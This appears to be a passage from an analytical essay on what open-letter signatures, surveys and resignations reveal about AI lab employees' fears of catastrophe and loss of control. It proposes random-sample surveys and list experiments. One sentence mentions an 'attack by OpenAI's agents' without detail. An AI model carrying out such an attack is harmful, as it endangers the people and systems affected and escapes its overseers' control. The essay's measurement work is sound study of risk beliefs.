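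Sofia Liguori's beliefs are easier to infer, because her conduct provides evidence beyond her signature. Liguori, of Google DeepMind, is listed on akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, and in October she resigned over Google's military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared that AI might turn against humanity. That contrast is fair about why she left, but she had other concerns too. Her resignation letter also called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". Her signature suggests that she is above average on L, but it doesn't show the concern that made her leave. Her resignation is strong evidence of a high M.

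Comparing the number of names on both letters with the number expected by chance could show whether the two concerns generally go together. Google had 124 named signers on *Pacing the Frontier* and, if half of the 573 Google employees who signed the military letter were named, about 290 on that letter. If both letters reached the same 10,000 employees and signing one had nothing to do with signing the other, about four names would appear on both. If both reached all 187,000 employees, there would probably be none. Twelve shared names would therefore be three times the number expected by chance in the first case and about 60 times in the second. Without knowing how many people each letter reached, we couldn't tell a weak connection from a very strong one.

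Even a large overlap in signatures might not mean that the two concerns are connected. Some people sign petitions readily and others never do, which would produce shared names even if M and L were unrelated.

Anonymity hides many of the people who signed both letters. About half the early signers of *We Will Not Be Divided* withheld their names, as did 35% of Google's signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. If people decided independently each time whether to give their names, only about a third of those who signed both letters would be visible on both lists. The share would be higher if the same people tend to give their names each time, but then the visible group would consist mainly of bolder employees.

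Job changes affect who can sign a letter. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon deal. A Google director left in June over the company's contracts, according to *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). Turner had also left by mid-July. None of them still worked at those companies two weeks later, when *Pacing the Frontier* invited employees of AI developers to sign. An analysis that counted their absence as low concern about losing control would make that concern look more separate from concern about military use than it is. To avoid this, an analyst would need to know where each person worked when each letter was open, and leave out the letters that person could not sign.

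## Checking signatures against surveys and conduct

Unlike an open letter, a survey can measure concern about the danger without attaching a demand, and it gives unworried people an answer to choose. But no developer seems to have published a survey of what its staff believe about risk, and none seems to have leaked in 2025 or 2026. The nearest substitute is a small survey from 2021.

### People working on long-term risk

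In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at OpenAI, DeepMind, non-profits and universities. The first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Forty-four people (38%) answered, and the median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

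Answers to the second question differed greatly by employer.

| Affiliation given | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| None | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 40% | 30% |

No respondent named DeepMind as their employer, so OpenAI is the only developer with a result. That result covers only people who worked on long-term risk, a small and unusual part of the company. Bensinger's contact there posted the request in an 85-person chat channel and asked only those who fitted the description to reply, so the number of eligible people is a guess. Another 17 respondents gave no affiliation, and their answers were higher than OpenAI's. If some of them were OpenAI staff who didn't want to link a gloomy answer to their employer, OpenAI's 26% is too low.

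The respondents all worked on the same problem, but their answers ranged from about 1% to about 99%. Bensinger also noticed that respondents who gave high probabilities were much more likely to comment on the substance. This somewhat supports the suspicion that the 70 comments on *Pacing the Frontier* over-represent frightened signers.

A survey's wording matters as much as a letter's. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) described a poll from the previous year that 75 of 135 safety and governance researchers answered. None of the organisations it names is a large developer. The median estimate of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, compared with 30% in Bensinger's survey, even though Clarke's question also covered deliberate misuse. Respondents had to choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made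 low answers look normal. MIRI staff also made up a larger share of Bensinger's sample.

A newer survey by AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, invites any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta to answer anonymously. AIWI plans to publish a report but promises not to compare or rank the companies, so that employees have no reason to make their own employer look better or worse. This should make the answers more honest, but it also means the report won't show whether staff at one company are more worried than staff at another.

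### AI researchers in general

Surveys of the wider field are much larger. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace has led the research group's survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest results were not published until September 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that respondents put the chance of human extinction, or of similarly lasting and severe harm to humanity, at 18% on average, with a median of 10%. About a tenth of the people approached responded, giving 1,489 answers.

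The previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents who had published in leading AI venues. Half gave a probability of 5% or more. A rise in the median from 5% to 10% may not reflect growing alarm, because wording alone has produced a difference of that size. In the 2022 survey, according to Fortune (2026), the typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified that humanity lost control of advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely.

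Survey results also depend on who responds. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If other sceptics did the same, the published median is too high. Grace argues that critics underestimate the survey's robustness, but a low response rate leaves room for a large error. If a tenth of those invited respond and half of them put the risk at 10% or more, the share of all invitees who would do so could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

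Severin Field's survey is smaller but asked about more beliefs. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), he emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) answered. He found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. They could sign an open letter containing only the first statement, and a reader would probably assume they found the usual warnings too mild.

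Field did not report results by employer, but he did separate industry from academia. Industry respondents were slightly more willing to call catastrophic risks overstated, scoring 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. This is weak evidence against the idea that people become more alarmed the closer they are to building AI. It rests on at most 18 people, and "industry" includes many companies that have never trained a large model.

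In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That is a stronger demand than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*, but a person can favour a slowdown out of concern about jobs or energy use, not only extinction.

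None of these surveys is a random sample of lab staff. AI Impacts and Field looked mainly for people who publish papers, which many engineers at developers don't do and recruiters and salespeople rarely do. Bensinger asked people who had already chosen to work on AI risk. The wider surveys mainly help check how to read a low signature count. If OpenAI's staff resembled AI Impacts' latest respondents, half would put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, which seems enough to accept the letter's phrase "a real risk". Only 3.3% signed, so in that case at least nine in ten of the staff who saw a serious danger would be missing from the list.

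### Leaving and staying

People risk little by answering an anonymous survey, so an observer may learn more from those who gave something up, most visibly by resigning. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at the company, only about 16 were left. He described those who left as "individually giving up", though he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons.

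Goldman named ten people who had left that year. At least four of them were on the first day's list of *Pacing the Frontier* signers: Jan Leike, John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov. Their resignations are consistent with their signatures. But Leike, Kirchner and Markov signed as employees of Anthropic, so leaving OpenAI had not ended their careers in AI. A resignation is strong evidence of worry only if the person explains it and had something to lose. The explanation matters because people also resign for other reasons. Sofia Liguori, for example, left Google DeepMind over military contracts, not extinction.

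Staying at a developer is even harder to interpret. The non-profit Palisade Research has published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a figure he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Both men take the danger seriously, so counting those who stay as unworried would misclassify Nanda and everyone who reasons as he does.

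The interviews can't show how common such views are, as Palisade admits. It approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more willing to be interviewed, and safety team members are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

Signatures could also be checked against political donations, which cost signers money but don't require them to change jobs. US campaigns have to disclose the names and employers of people who give them more than $200, so an analyst could match donors in the 2026 elections to the named signers of a letter. A gift to a group that campaigns only on AI would be fairly clear evidence of a policy preference, while a gift to a candidate who supports AI regulation would be weaker evidence because the donor may care more about taxes or abortion. Foreign staff without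 permanent residence can't legally donate, so their absence from the records wouldn't show anything about their views.

### Jacob Coxon

Coxon's entry in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* gives only his name and the word "Anthropic". He resigned six weeks after the statement came out. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes posts in which he said that he had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

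His resignation cost him money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees' shares don't start to vest until they have stayed for six. Someone who just wanted a different job could have waited another eight weeks. He also still owned shares in OpenAI, which his warning could only hurt. Observers don't know how much he gave up, and his posts brought him attention, with more than 115 million views for the first. Even so, resigning is much better evidence of strong belief than adding his name to a list that his chief executive had also signed.

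The text he signed in July required much less than this. By September, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he was suggesting "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, so his fear, like the concern expressed in the letter, was about future systems. The letter is consistent with what he said later, but would not have led a reader to expect it.

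So a person with an extreme fear can sign a very mild statement, though his fear may also have grown in the six weeks between, when more details of the attack by OpenAI's agents came out. But his case doesn't show how many of the other 532 signers from Anthropic feel the same way. The public would have heard of Coxon whether he was the only one or one of 500. If 1% of signers with such fears resign publicly within six weeks, we should expect one resignation from 100 of them, but if the rate is 0.2%, it would take 500. Nobody knows the rate, and signers who are mildly concerned and content at work don't make the news.

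A few other signers have made their beliefs public. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and Nanda gave a similar figure for extinction. Ghaffary recalled in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Dario Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". So Coxon isn't alone, but people who publish their probability of doom probably aren't typical of those who don't.

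Coxon also made claims about his colleagues, which would be more useful than his own case if they were reliable. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but tell him privately that they are afraid. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand them well. According to TechSpot, he also said that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones. These last two claims match the signatures, since Anthropic had the highest share and senior people seem to have signed unusually often.

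Reporters found colleagues who agreed with Coxon. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a reprinted New York Times report, quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying". The report draws on about a dozen employees at several companies, six of whom said that some staff were urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards exist. It is therefore implausible that Coxon invented the mood. But colleagues can also see what someone writes in a company chat, and anyone who thought he was exaggerating had little reason to say so that week.

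Even well-informed insiders can misjudge what their peers believe. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would put the chance of a permanent and drastic loss of value from unsolved safety problems above 10%. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. The field had changed by then and the sample was small, but he concluded that he should have been less confident. Coxon's phrase "the people building AI" covers thousands of employees, most of whom he can't have met.

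### A survey of random staff

A better measure would start with a complete staff list from each developer. An outside body would randomly sample researchers and other staff separately from each list, and ask everyone sampled the same questions in the same week. It would first ask how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how soon it might happen, and then what governments or companies should do.

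A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, suggested a similar division of labour for measuring how much AI speeds up research, in which outsiders would write the questions and the labs would put them to their own staff. For beliefs about risk, the outsiders should also collect the answers, because employees may not trust a survey run by their employer.

The sample doesn't need to be huge. For a yes-or-no question, 400 answers from a large company give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Nonresponse is a bigger problem. If 60% of the people asked respond, and half of them say yes, the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. If 90% respond, the range shrinks to between 45% and 55%. Spending money on reminders, or on paying people for their time, would therefore help more than spending it on a larger sample.

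The survey should also ask whether people saw *Pacing the Frontier* while they could sign it, whether they agreed with it, and whether they signed. Their answers would show how many staff the letter reached and how often worried and unworried staff signed, which the list of names can't show. In a sample of 420 people at OpenAI, only about 14 would be signers, too few for a reliable estimate. Since most of the names are public, the survey's organisers could invite extra signers and give each of them less weight in the results for the whole company.

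If staff know that a survey will compare companies, some may shade their answers to protect their employer's reputation, as AIWI's promise not to rank companies implies. Others may not believe that their answers are anonymous.

### Asking without hearing the answer

A *list experiment* lets people report a view without revealing that they hold it. Suppose an outside body picks 2,000 employees of one company and splits them at random into two groups of 1,000. Each person reads a list of statements and reports how many are true of them, but not which ones.

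1. The first group sees four harmless statements: "I have a doctorate", "I have worked for another AI company", "I joined in the past year" and "I work from home at least once a week".
2. The second group sees the same four, plus "I think my employer should stop training more powerful models".
3. The first group's answers average 1.9, and the second group's average 2.3.
4. The groups are random, so the second group would also have averaged about 1.9 on the harmless statements. The remaining 0.4 comes from the fifth statement, which means that about 40% of staff agree with it.

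If someone in the second group answers "three", neither the employer nor the researchers can tell whether the fifth statement is one of the three. An answer of "five" does reveal that the person counted it, so researchers should choose four harmless statements that hardly anyone would find all true.

The method works only if people count honestly and the fifth statement doesn't change how they answer the other four. If that statement is startling, some people might give a lower number to be safe, which would make the estimate too low.

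It also needs a very large sample, because the harmless statements add noise. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s in the counts (a measure of how much they vary from person to person), the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(2s² / n).

If s is 1 and 40% of staff hold the view, the margins are as follows.

| Total answers | Asking directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4 points | ±18 points |
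| 2,000 | ±2 points | ±9 points |
| 6,000 | ±1 point | ±5 points |

In the example, the true share could easily be anywhere from 31% to 49%. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 6,000 answers, more than Anthropic's headcount on LinkedIn. If two companies are compared with 2,000 answers each, the margin on the difference is about 12 points, so the survey would detect only a wide gap. Better statements help a little. If the list includes both "I joined in the past year" and "I joined more than three years ago", nobody can count both statements, so the totals vary less. Reducing s from 1 to 0.7 halves the number of answers needed.

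The organisers could also ask the first group the sensitive question directly after it had finished its list. If 25% said yes openly and the list experiment gave 40%, about 15% of staff would be hiding the view. This would be a direct estimate of preference falsification, though with a wide margin of error.

Employees at different companies are probably afraid to state different views. At Meta, they may find it awkward to admit that AI frightens them, while at Anthropic, where colleagues cheered Coxon in the company chat, they may find it more awkward to say that the danger is exaggerated. A third random group could get the statement that the danger is exaggerated as its fifth item, and the same subtraction would estimate how many people at each company privately agree.
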